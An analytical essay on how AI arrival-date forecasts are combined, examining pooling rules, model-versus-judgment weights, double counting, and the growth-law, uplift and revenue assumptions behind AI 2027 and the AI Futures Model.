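Averaging dates makes a large difference even at the median. The review gives the medians of three of the five models only as later than some year. Using those years as the medians gives the earliest possible average, which is 2102 with Epoch AI's average weights. The insights-based model has a weight of only 0.03, but changing its median from 2100 to 3000 adds 27 years to the average, and changing it to 10,000 adds 237. For respondent 7, who gave that model a weight of 0.15, the average date is 2211 at the earliest, while the mixture's median is near 2100. In a mixture, a model with a very late median contributes a low probability to each earlier date, and it makes no difference whether that median is 3000 or 10,000.

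Two methods of combining the same Samotsvety forecasts gave similar medians but very different 90% dates. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) averages the eight forecasters' dates and reports a median of 2041 and a 90% date of 2164. Two forecasters gave no 90% date because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever arriving, so the 90% average excludes them. Atkinson, one of the review's three authors, instead fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers and pooled the curves geometrically. His median was 2043, two years later, and his 90% date was 2104, sixty years earlier.

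Most of the change for late dates came from fitting the curves. Averaging the forecasters' own probabilities for 2100 gives 81%, and pooling them geometrically gives 82%. After curve fitting, the figure is 89%.

Two other judgments have similar problems. Karnofsky gave more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted his curve to only the last two figures because the first is a lower bound. The curve gives 24% by 2030, and Epoch AI cautioned that it probably missed important parts of his view. Cotra's fitted curve reaches 90% by 2077 and 97% by 2100. But in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra wrote that her probability would climb only very slowly to 75% if the models behind her early dates were wrong. Replacing 97% with 80% would lower the combined judgment for 2100 from 88% to about 83%.

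*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022) shows a sharper contrast between rules. It combined biological anchors, semi-informative priors and an expert survey in two ways, both using weights of 0.65, 0.05 and 0.30, which favor the narrower distributions. Averaging the three curves gave a 19% probability by 2036. Treating the forecasts as separate measurements of one date, which also narrows the combined distribution, gave 8%. Karnofsky's 10% lies between the two results. The second rule has the weakness already described for the anchors.

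Commenting on Sevilla's forum summary of *Literature review of TAI timelines* (2023), a reader, Daniel Eth, objected that brain emulation is a separate route to TAI. But a mixture treats the models as rival accounts of a single arrival. If TAI can come by either of two routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the chance for either alone.

The other four models together give a 29% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2100. If the emulation model is taken at face value and added as an independent second route, with a 25% chance by 2050 and an 88% chance by 2100, those figures rise to 47% and 94%. No respondent's weights move the forecast that far above the average. But the respondents gave the emulation model little weight partly because its projections of computing power had already failed. If they thought it had only a 3% chance of being right, the second route would add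 about half a percentage point by 2050. Sevilla also replied that many of the other models, including the outside-view ones, already allow for emulation implicitly, in which case adding it as a separate route would count it twice.

So Epoch AI's warning is true for some rules and dates, but false for the two rules it used at the dates it tabulated. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) states that the rule can largely determine the quality of a combined forecast, and describes an empirical approach of trying several rules on events with known outcomes and keeping the best. There are no such outcomes for TAI, so the choice of rule depends on why the forecasts differ. The either-or calculation is suitable only for separate routes.

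### The weight between models and judgments

Epoch AI also said that the combined judgments were less sensitive to these choices, and the respondents' weights support this claim. With each respondent's weights, the geometric pool gives 20% to 26% by 2030, 54% to 59% by 2050 and 85% to 92% by 2100. All eight pools have a median before 2050. Respondent 3 gave Cotra's personal forecast a weight of 0.47 and respondent 5 gave it 0.05, yet their figures for 2050 are less than one percentage point apart, because Cotra, Samotsvety and Metaculus all gave about 60%.

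The review never combines the two families, so the respondents did not have to say how much weight each family deserved. That weight matters more than any they gave. The table mixes Epoch AI's two published combinations, and the medians in the middle three rows are interpolated estimates.

| Weight on judgments | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
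| 0.25 | 12% | 34.5% | 62.5% | 2070s |
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 42% | 71% | early 2060s |
| 0.75 | 21% | 49.5% | 79.5% | about 2051 |
| 1 | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

The combined forecast gives at least a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 only if the judgments have a weight of about 0.77 or more. A weight of 0.12 is enough to give a 10% chance by 2030, which no weighting of the five models alone could produce. Both families give at least a 25% chance by 2050, so any weighting of the two does too. However, respondent 5's weights on the models alone would give less than 25%.

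Vasco Grilo, who worked on the 2022 test of Karnofsky's forecast, asked in a comment on Sevilla's post how much weight each family should have, noting that the two medians are 44 years apart and average 2067. Even at equal weights, the mixture's median comes several years before 2067, because the judgments' cumulative probability rises quickly in the 2030s and 2040s while the models' rises slowly over centuries.

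Epoch AI excluded some forecasts before anyone voted, which in effect gave them a weight of zero. It included only forecasts that came with a detailed explanation and were easy to express as probabilities. That ruled out the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's early dates and Roodman's *Modelling the Human Trajectory*, which extrapolates the long-run growth of the world economy. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* summarises Roodman's projection as implying explosive growth by 2043 to 2065, much earlier than any of the three outside-view models in the review would suggest. A reader also asked Sevilla about evidence from financial markets. He replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had extracted a full distribution from interest rates, because doing so requires several assumptions, including how fast the economy would grow after TAI.

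### Counting the same evidence twice

Averaging the judgments with the models counts the models twice, because the people who made the judgments already knew the models. Epoch AI described the models as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgments as "posterior-forming", meaning that the models supply a starting point and the judgments are what people believe after considering the models along with everything else.

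Some of the forecasts draw on the same sources. Karnofsky writes that he drew his overall forecast from several technical reports, and his summary lists biological anchors, semi-informative priors and a survey of AI researchers. The survey dates from 2016 and belongs to the same series as the 2022 survey in Epoch AI's table. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions have stayed the same. Yagudin and colleagues say that some Samotsvety members still gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors and Laplace's rule, even after the group shifted towards the inside view.

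Cotra's personal forecast is the clearest case of overlap between the models. In 2020 it was close to the output of biological anchors, because other ways of thinking about the question did little to change her view. Her update keeps that model but revises its inputs, for example by lowering the bar for TAI to systems that automate most of AI research. It raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Epoch AI noted that respondents who trusted biological anchors also tended to trust her personal forecast. The correlation between respondents' weights for the two is about 0.6, but it falls to about 0.3 without respondent 3, who gave both the highest weight.

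Suppose, for illustration, that the five models contribute 30% of the judges' combined forecast for 2050 and other evidence contributes 70%. The other evidence must then imply a probability of about 70%, since 0.3 × 27% + 0.7 × 70% = 57%. An analyst who gives the two families equal weight probably means to balance the models against everything else. But the models also account for 30% of the judgments, so their total weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the result is 42%. Weighting the models and the other evidence equally would give 48%. The analyst could correct for this by putting more weight on the judgments, but would need to know the models' share of them, which the judges did not publish.

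Double counting is not always a mistake. Someone who believes the judges gave the models too little weight can add more on purpose, as long as they recognise that they are counting the models twice.

The judges had also influenced one another. Cotra said that most of her social circle expected early dates, and that after her update she might be near the median of the people she spent most time with. A reader of Sevilla's post wished it were easier to tell how independent the ten forecasts were, and assumed that Metaculus users had considered the other forecasts and the models. The judgments agree closely, which makes their combination insensitive to the weights, but this agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five separate investigations would be.

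However, no weighting of the five models, under a mixture or geometric pooling, could have produced any of the judgments in the table. Every judgment is at least 12% by 2030, and no model's figure is above 8%. The Samotsvety and Metaculus forecasts are each more than three times the highest model's figure. Apart from Karnofsky's figure, which depends heavily on the fitted curve, the judges' higher numbers for 2030 must come from different inputs or from evidence that the models left out. Epoch AI thought recent progress in machine learning was the most likely explanation.

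## AI 2027 and its successor: the weight on faster-than-exponential growth

METR, whose measurements Scott Alexander used to criticise Cotra's shortest horizon, expresses an AI system's ability as a length of time, called its time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system has a time horizon of one hour if it completes about half of the tasks that take those people an hour.

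In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which a "superhuman coder" appears in March 2027, along with *Timelines Forecast*, a separate forecast of when one would actually appear. *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. It uses a stricter time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time, and starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

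### Two methods and an overall judgment

The first method, time-horizon extension, projects the trend forward until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put that threshold at 10 years of human work, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. The method then adds some time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and accounts for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

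The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts by estimating when AI will match the best human scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering. It then estimates how long developers will need to close each remaining gap between that system and one that can do real work at an AI company. One such gap is between working on small programs and working on large, complex ones.

The forecasters also gave all-things-considered forecasts, which accounted for factors that neither method covers, such as geopolitics and the economy. In the table, the medians for the two methods come from the AI Futures Project, and the overall medians come from Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the work.

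| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Lifland's overall median of 2030 is later than the median from either of his two methods, so no weighting of the two produces it. He chose a later date mainly because he expected the factors he hadn't modelled to cause more delay than acceleration. The forecast's published weights apply within the methods, to the possible shapes of the growth curve.

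### Three growth laws

The forecasters considered three ways the time horizon might grow, before counting any help from AI in AI research. Each doubling takes the same time under exponential growth, less time than the one before under superexponential growth, and more under subexponential growth. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland gave these probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and Jurkovic gave 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Each simulation follows one of the three, so the output is a mixture weighted by these probabilities.

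In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T(1 + d + d² + ... + dⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n increases, so the total never exceeds T/(1 − d). The forecasters' median for T was 4.5 months, and d was 0.9, which gives a limit of 45 months. With a start date of April 2025, the horizon would become infinite in January 2029. The next table assumes 2,000 working hours in a year.

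| Horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 | 18 | 15 |
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1 million years | 32.9 | 148 | 44 |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 |

The choice of growth law matters much more when the threshold is high. The two laws give dates 16 months apart at Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half, and three years apart at Lifland's higher threshold.

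A simplified version of the first method shows the effect of changing the weight on faster-than-exponential growth while the other two weights keep their ratio of 9 to 2. It uses Lifland's threshold and a first doubling time with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% chance of being between about 2.4 and 8.5 months. In the subexponential case, each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. The calculation leaves out AI's contribution to research, so its dates are later than the published ones.

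| Weight on superexponential growth | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 38% | 2032.1 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 48% | 2031.2 |
| 0.45 | 21% | 61% | 2030.0 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 74% | 2029.0 |
| 1 | 41% | 89% | 2028.3 |

As the weight on superexponential growth increases over the whole sweep, the median arrival date moves by less than four years, but the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 rises about ninefold. That probability reaches 10% at a weight of 0.15. It differs by only two percentage points between Lifland's and Jurkovic's weights, so the choice between them matters less than whether to give superexponential growth almost no weight.

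### Was 45% too much?

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the forecast and its code. One of the main objections was that the forecasters had given far too much weight to a curve with little evidence behind it. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), the AI Futures Project conceded that its reasoning had been underdeveloped, but said the weight should have been higher than 45%.

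The response gives two arguments for this. The first is that an AI much better than people at every coding task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Only superexponential growth can reach an infinite horizon with finite computation. METR's original paper on time horizons had made a similar argument.

The AI Futures Project argues that an AI could have an infinite horizon even if some tasks remained too hard for it, because horizons measure how long a task takes people, not how hard it is. An infinite horizon requires only that the AI can do whatever people can do, however long it takes them. The group allows that success might fall below 80% on extremely long tasks, which would make the horizon very long but finite.

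Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that growth must eventually speed up. The horizon could keep doubling at a steady rate until it passed 10 years, and the argument would then be irrelevant to when a superhuman coder arrives. Lifland considers this delay conceivable but expects the acceleration to become noticeable earlier.

His second argument is about when the acceleration would begin. Long projects depend heavily on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Lifland thinks these skills carry over between long tasks better than the specialised knowledge needed for short tasks does, so doublings should become easier as tasks get longer. Titotal doubted this for language models, because they have far more examples and tutorials to learn from on short jobs than on year-long ones.

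Lifland also estimated how much easier doublings become at different horizons, without first checking what his answers implied for the model. Comparing hours with weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. He concluded that a constant d was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones, and said he expected substantial acceleration to start at horizons between weeks and months.

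Superexponential growth brings the forecast forward much less if it starts late. If doublings take a steady 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one month, and only then shorten by 10% each time, the horizon takes 65 months to reach 10 years, compared with 73 months under the exponential law and 37 months if the shortening starts immediately. If the later doublings shorten by 30% each time instead, it takes 56 months. Someone could therefore be 90% sure that growth will become superexponential and still reject most of the probability of early arrival that the original curve produced.

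Lifland's May 2025 update allowed superexponential growth to start later in a simulation. Titotal read the code as making growth superexponential from the beginning in about 25% of simulations, superexponential only later in about 65%, and subexponential in 10%. Titotal saw no good reason for the delayed start. Lifland answered that the case for superexponential growth is much stronger at long horizons.

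### The starting point, the past data and the bugs

Titotal also pointed out that the limit T/(1 − d) does not depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that started at 15 minutes. The AI Futures Project answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because a weaker AI would be at an earlier point on the same curve.

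There are about 36 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes. With d at 0.9, working backwards gives about 16 years for the first doubling, and the horizon would become infinite after 163 years instead of 45 months. This removes the absurd result, but it also makes the forecast depend on having the right doubling time for the current horizon.

Past measurements can't establish the curve's shape. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data. Both of titotal's curves were superexponential, so a weight on "superexponential growth" is incomplete unless the curve is specified.

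The word "exponential" also caused confusion. The forecasters' exponential law described growth before counting AI's help with research. Once they added that help, the horizon grew faster than exponentially over time, even in simulations that used the exponential law. Without the qualification the group added to its description, a reader who expects AI to speed up its own development could put extra weight on the superexponential law and count the same acceleration twice.

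Titotal ran the model backwards to compare it with past horizons, and the exponential case fitted better than the superexponential one. The mismatch led the forecasters to a bug in their estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, research should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Fixing the bug made the superexponential case fit much better and the exponential case fit worse. The forecasters admitted that the improvement was largely luck, and they don't treat the fit as strong evidence for either case.

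Correcting that bug alone moved the median nine months later. Together with other corrections and improvements, some suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, it moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland said the updated model would still give more than 10% by then for someone who was very confident that growth has no built-in acceleration but accepted the model's other assumptions. The code is public, so anyone could test this. In *The practical value of flawed models*, one reader recalls setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious.

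### How the second method used the first

Benchmarks-and-gaps used the same kind of time-horizon projection as the first method, so it was not an independent check on the growth law. It applied this projection after AI matched the best human scores on RE-Bench, up to a lower threshold of about half a month, and then added the remaining gaps. The choice of law had less effect here because the horizon had to grow less.

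Titotal found several inconsistencies in how the forecasters had combined the parts of their model. For example, they had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but their simulations used the forecasters' own estimates of the date instead of the curve's. The AI Futures Project said that the curve had informed those estimates, and it clarified its explanation. It also defended using judgment to adjust the fitted date.

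The forecasters had also shortened the doubling time from when AI matched the best human scores on RE-Bench, partly to allow for superexponential growth. But they did this in every simulation, including the exponential ones, where the doubling time should have stayed constant. The AI Futures Project agreed that this was not ideal but expected little effect on the results. It also accepted that it might have assumed slower horizon growth for one of the later gaps than the superexponential case implied. Because of these errors, the simulations did not fully separate the two growth laws, so changing the weight in the second method would not have cleanly replaced one law with the other.

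### One number in place of three weights

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive. It has no RE-Bench stage and measures progress in effective compute, which is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

A single number, the doubling-difficulty growth factor, now determines the shape of the curve. It is the same d as before, but applied to effective compute instead of time. Each doubling of the horizon needs d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the previous one. The AI Futures Project used a median of 0.92 for d. A forecaster now chooses a probability distribution for d instead of weights for three laws.

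Using the earlier starting values, and assuming steady growth in effective compute, the horizon would reach 10 years after these intervals:

| d | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 28 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.92 | 42 | 56 |
| 0.95 | 51 | 90 |
| 1.00 | 73 | never |
| 1.05 | 109 | never |

The effect is far larger in the full model. METR's Thomas Kwa reports in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) that changing d could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The later date assumes that d is 1, which means plain exponential growth.

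The high threshold and slowing growth in computing power probably explain much of the difference. The model's median horizon for an Automated Coder is 125 years, about 20 doublings from 15 minutes. With d at 0.92, the twentieth doubling needs only about a fifth as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the first. With d at 1, it needs as many as the first, and in the model computing power is growing more slowly by then. The same weight can therefore move this forecast by two decades, though it moved the simplified one by less than four years.

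The new model's dates were about three to five years later than the old one's, even though the forecasters now favoured superexponential growth more strongly. They attributed the later dates mainly to expecting less help from AI before it can do all the coding.

### Kwa's model without time horizons

Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine d. His alternative has eight parameters instead of 33 and leaves out time horizons altogether. It forecasts f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, as

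f = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = v(log(C × S) − log E)

C is the amount of computation, S is the efficiency of AI software, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The number v determines how quickly automation increases with effective compute. When x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 50% to 73%.

Automation then speeds up software progress. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so when a share f of tasks is automated, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour. Progress also depends on computing power and becomes harder as software improves. Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that favour later dates: horizon growth is not superexponential, AI never does every task, and doing more of the automated tasks can't make up for slow human ones.

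The METR note gives a median of late 2032 for 99% automation in one passage and mid-2032 in another. This milestone differs from the Automated Coder because it covers all AI research and development work. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and described its parameter values as educated guesses.

The narrow range of dates depends heavily on Kwa's range for v. If AI could do 37.5% of the tasks at the start of 2026, x must rise by 5.1 to reach 99%. Kwa assumed that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant, 1/v values of 1.5 and 4.2, the ends of his range, would give 99% automation in early 2029 and mid-2034. A value of 8 would give late 2041.

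Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040. He also doubted that data on uplift (how much AI increases researchers' output) would narrow the range of dates much more than time horizons do. Kwa agreed that his own overall view was less certain than the model's forecast.

But Kwa argued that recent growth in automation is already evidence against the latest dates. He took uplift at the start of 2026 to be 1.6, meaning that AI was worth having 1.6 times as many engineers, which implies 37.5% automation in his model. If automation was at most 20% a year earlier, x rose by at least about 0.88 in that year. At that rate, research would be 95% automated at a horizon of 14 years, rather than the 125 years in the AI Futures Model. He estimated that this would bring the date forward from 2049 to about 2045 or earlier, even with d at 1.

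The figure of 1.6 came from the AI Futures Project's website, and Lifland said it should have been 1.8. The next table shows how much the slope depends on such guesses. Its last column gives the time to 95% automation if x kept rising at the same yearly rate.

| Automated at start of 2025 | Automated at start of 2026 | Rise in x over the year | Further years to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37.5% (uplift of 1.6) | 0.88 | 3.9 |
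| 20% | 44% (uplift of 1.8) | 1.16 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 37.5% (uplift of 1.6) | 0.34 | 10.3 |

Kwa's reasoning is sound if both figures are right, but nobody had measured either well. The METR note says a proper test against data from before 2026 probably isn't feasible, because AI had automated so little before 2025. Both men thought uplift could plausibly become the better guide by the end of 2026.

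### Evidence that could shift the weight

Repeated uplift studies would help most with Kwa's question of how quickly automation is increasing. The METR note suggests running randomised trials, examining records of real coding sessions, and asking staff at AI companies. A steep rise would lower the probability of the late dates that come from a d near 1, but it would not directly show whether the horizon's doubling time was shrinking. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added uplift and revenue methods to its time-horizon method.

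Time will also provide some evidence. In the simplified calculation with Lifland's weights, reaching the end of 2027 without a superhuman coder would lower the weight on superexponential growth from 0.45 to 0.34, because the probability of that outcome is 59% under superexponential growth and 94% under exponential growth.

The most direct evidence of superexponential growth would be a doubling time that keeps getting shorter as horizons lengthen. A single speed-up is not enough. METR's data in early 2025 suggested that the doubling time had fallen from about seven months to about four. That could have been the start of a superexponential trend, a change to a faster exponential one, or a temporary jump. The AI Futures Project agreed that the drop wasn't strong evidence of superexponential growth.

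Individual results are even harder to interpret, because the doubling time they imply depends on the starting date. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. That implies a doubling time of about seven months counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, or about five counting from the forecast's publication on 1 April. The AI Futures Project puts the second figure at four months, but it appears to count 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August, which are 4.2 months apart.

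Six doublings take the horizon from 15 minutes to 16 hours. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling time falls from 4.5 months to 2.4. Six more doublings would bring the horizon to about six months of work. They would take 11 months if the doubling time kept shrinking at that rate and 14 months if it stayed at 2.4. After 11 months, the horizons in the two cases would differ only by a factor of about 2.5, so the measurements would have to be fairly accurate to tell them apart.

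METR cannot yet measure horizons of that length accurately. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When the AI Futures Project wrote its response in late 2025, the longest task in METR's set took people about 30 hours. If an AI succeeds at nearly all the available tasks, the results give little information about where its success rate would fall to 50%. The difference between an estimate of 20 hours and one of 50 could then reflect the choice of a few tasks more than a difference in ability, yet the predictions of the two growth laws differ by that same factor of 2.5.

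Results also depend on the type of task and the required success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* considers software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts that AI's 90% horizon on them would be hours or days instead of months, and would depend heavily on which tasks the testers include. Lifland expects the acceleration to begin at horizons of weeks to months, so testing his view would require timing skilled people on many tasks of that length.

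## The AI Futures Model in August 2026: three methods, three sets of weights

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model used only time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave two reasons for wanting other methods. Nobody knows what time horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree so strongly about the growth law for time horizons that their forecasts differ vastly. The three forecasters therefore added a method based on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies, and another based on company revenue. Each forecaster chose weights for the three methods, and the model mixes the results.

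### How the methods fit into one model

The model first projects effective compute over time, based on how much computing power companies will have, how many researchers they will employ and how much AI will speed up the research. Each method then estimates how much effective compute an AC requires, and the AC arrives when the projection reaches that amount.

In the time-horizon method, the forecaster chooses the horizon an AC would need and estimates how quickly horizons lengthen as effective compute grows. The result can depend heavily on the forecaster's general impressions. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, his median estimate at the time, this change alone makes the forecast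 arrival date about six months earlier.

The uplift method uses an existing part of the model that estimates how much AI helps programmers at each level of capability. Three settings control this part: today's uplift, how the difficulty of coding tasks varies, and the capability at which AI can do every task. The time-horizon and revenue methods supply the last setting directly, while the uplift method calculates it from how fast uplift is growing today.

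AI Futures Project published the three sets of weights only as an image. In the text, it states that uplift gets the most weight, which must be more than a third because there are three methods. The forecasters prefer uplift partly because they have a clearer idea of the uplift an AC would provide than of its time horizon or the revenue it would bring. They also expect uplift to grow more steadily with effective compute than time horizons do. However, they consider time horizons easier to measure than uplift and a more direct measure of coding ability than revenue.

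### The uplift calculation

A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives programmers no help, so the gain from AI is uplift minus one. The simplified version assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift is u now and A when the AC arrives, and the gain doubles every D months, the wait in months is

D × log₂((A − 1)/(u − 1))

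Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an AC, and a doubling time of 5 months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 puts the AC's arrival in May 2028. An app that Lifland and colleagues published for this calculation gives the same month.

The evidence about today's uplift is inconsistent. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026, the geometric mean of the answers was 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgment Kokotajlo respects, privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research and development, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

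Anthropic's surveys are also the main evidence for the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. The forecasters corrected for this and got a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower.

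The surveys are not fully comparable. The 1.25 figure is a median from staff selected for heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean. The forecasters think employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that this would distort the doubling time only if the bias had grown significantly. Their argument holds if employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor. Even then, the starting point would be too high, and each halving of today's gain delays the AC by one doubling time.

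The next table changes one of Kokotajlo's three numbers at a time.

| Number varied | Low value | Arrival at low value | High value | Arrival at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift now | 1.2 | May 2029 | 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | November 2027 | 7 months | February 2029 |
| Uplift of an AC | 10 | December 2027 | 32 | September 2028 |

The two values for current uplift are the top of METR's range and the Anthropic survey result, and they give AC dates about 20 months apart. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible value, and it would delay the AC until spring 2030. The 32 in the bottom row is the full model's median, which the forecasters think is a little high because it ignores that AI can do coding tasks less efficiently than people. The 7 months and the uplift of 10 are illustrative.

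The uplift of an AC has the smallest effect in the table, which supports the forecasters' preference for this method. Raising it from 10 to 40 would delay the AC by about 11 months. In the AI 2027 forecast, by contrast, Lifland and Jurkovic chose time horizons for a superhuman coder that differed by a factor of 80. With a steady doubling time of four months, that difference amounts to about 25 months.

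A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post questioned whether any uplift can indicate that an AC has arrived. A company will dismiss its programmers only if AI can work without them, and no speed-up of human programmers shows that it can. In Kwa's simple formula, automating 95% of tasks lets people put 20 times as much labour into each remaining task, but AI still can't do the other 5%.

The full model deals with this by fitting an S-shaped curve whose ceiling is above 100%, so the share of tasks that AI can do passes 100% at a finite level of capability. The forecasters chose this ceiling because they think AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The objection still applies to the simplified version, where the forecaster has to guess which uplift corresponds to complete automation. Today's uplift is also weak evidence of how hard the last few tasks will be.

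### What revenue adds

The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's score combining results from many benchmarks. In the model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. The method assumes that the annual revenue of the leading AI developer, excluding chipmakers such as Nvidia, multiplies by a fixed factor for each point gained. It then extrapolates to the revenue that the forecasters think a company would have when it first built an AC.

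So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the model uses a current rate of progress of 15 points a year. Simple extrapolation would therefore give tenfold growth each year, as Anthropic has had for several years. The forecasters expected growth to slow soon and used a median current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

The forecasters acknowledged that revenue depends on more than capability. A company can earn more by using more of its computing power to serve customers instead of training models, or by charging more relative to its costs. Even if neither changed, revenue might not keep multiplying by the same factor for each ECI point. They tried to allow for these problems intuitively when choosing their numbers.

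The revenue that corresponds to an AC is also a guess. If the right figure is ten times what a forecaster assumes, the forecast date is about 14 months too early at sevenfold growth and 17 months too early at fivefold growth. A comment on the forum version of the April update, *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), suggested using as a benchmark whether revenue from AI coding seems likely to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. Even that would show only that customers value the tools highly, since they could still need their engineers to use them.

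### Why the weights barely move the median

The three methods gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues found this surprising and took it as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust. Kokotajlo wrote that the methods had given him "basically the same answer, independently".

A combined median lies between the lowest and highest component medians. Kokotajlo's three medians are within six months of each other, so changing the weights can't move his combined median by more than six months, whatever weights he uses.

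The change in the forecasts from April to August is a rough test of how much the weights matter. In April, the time-horizon method effectively had all the weight, and the medians were mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. In August, when the new methods probably had most of the weight, the medians were November 2027 and January 2030, each about half a year earlier. The forecasters also changed other parts of the forecast, so the weights may not explain the whole shift.

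The tails may still depend on the weights. Suppose all three methods have a median of December 2027, but the uplift method gives a 10% chance that no AC arrives before 2035 and the time-horizon method gives 30%. Moving all the weight from uplift to time horizons would triple that chance without changing the median. Such a difference is plausible because a forecaster who thinks horizons may grow only exponentially has to allow for very late dates.

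The three forecasters also disagree mostly about late dates. The next table gives their final forecasts, including the adjustments they made after mixing.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

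The 10% dates are five months apart, while the 90% dates are 40 years apart. If each forecaster's three methods give similar medians, the two-year gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians must come mainly from the numbers they entered into each method and from their later adjustments, not from their weights. Averaging their weights would therefore do little to close that gap.

### Is the agreement independent evidence?

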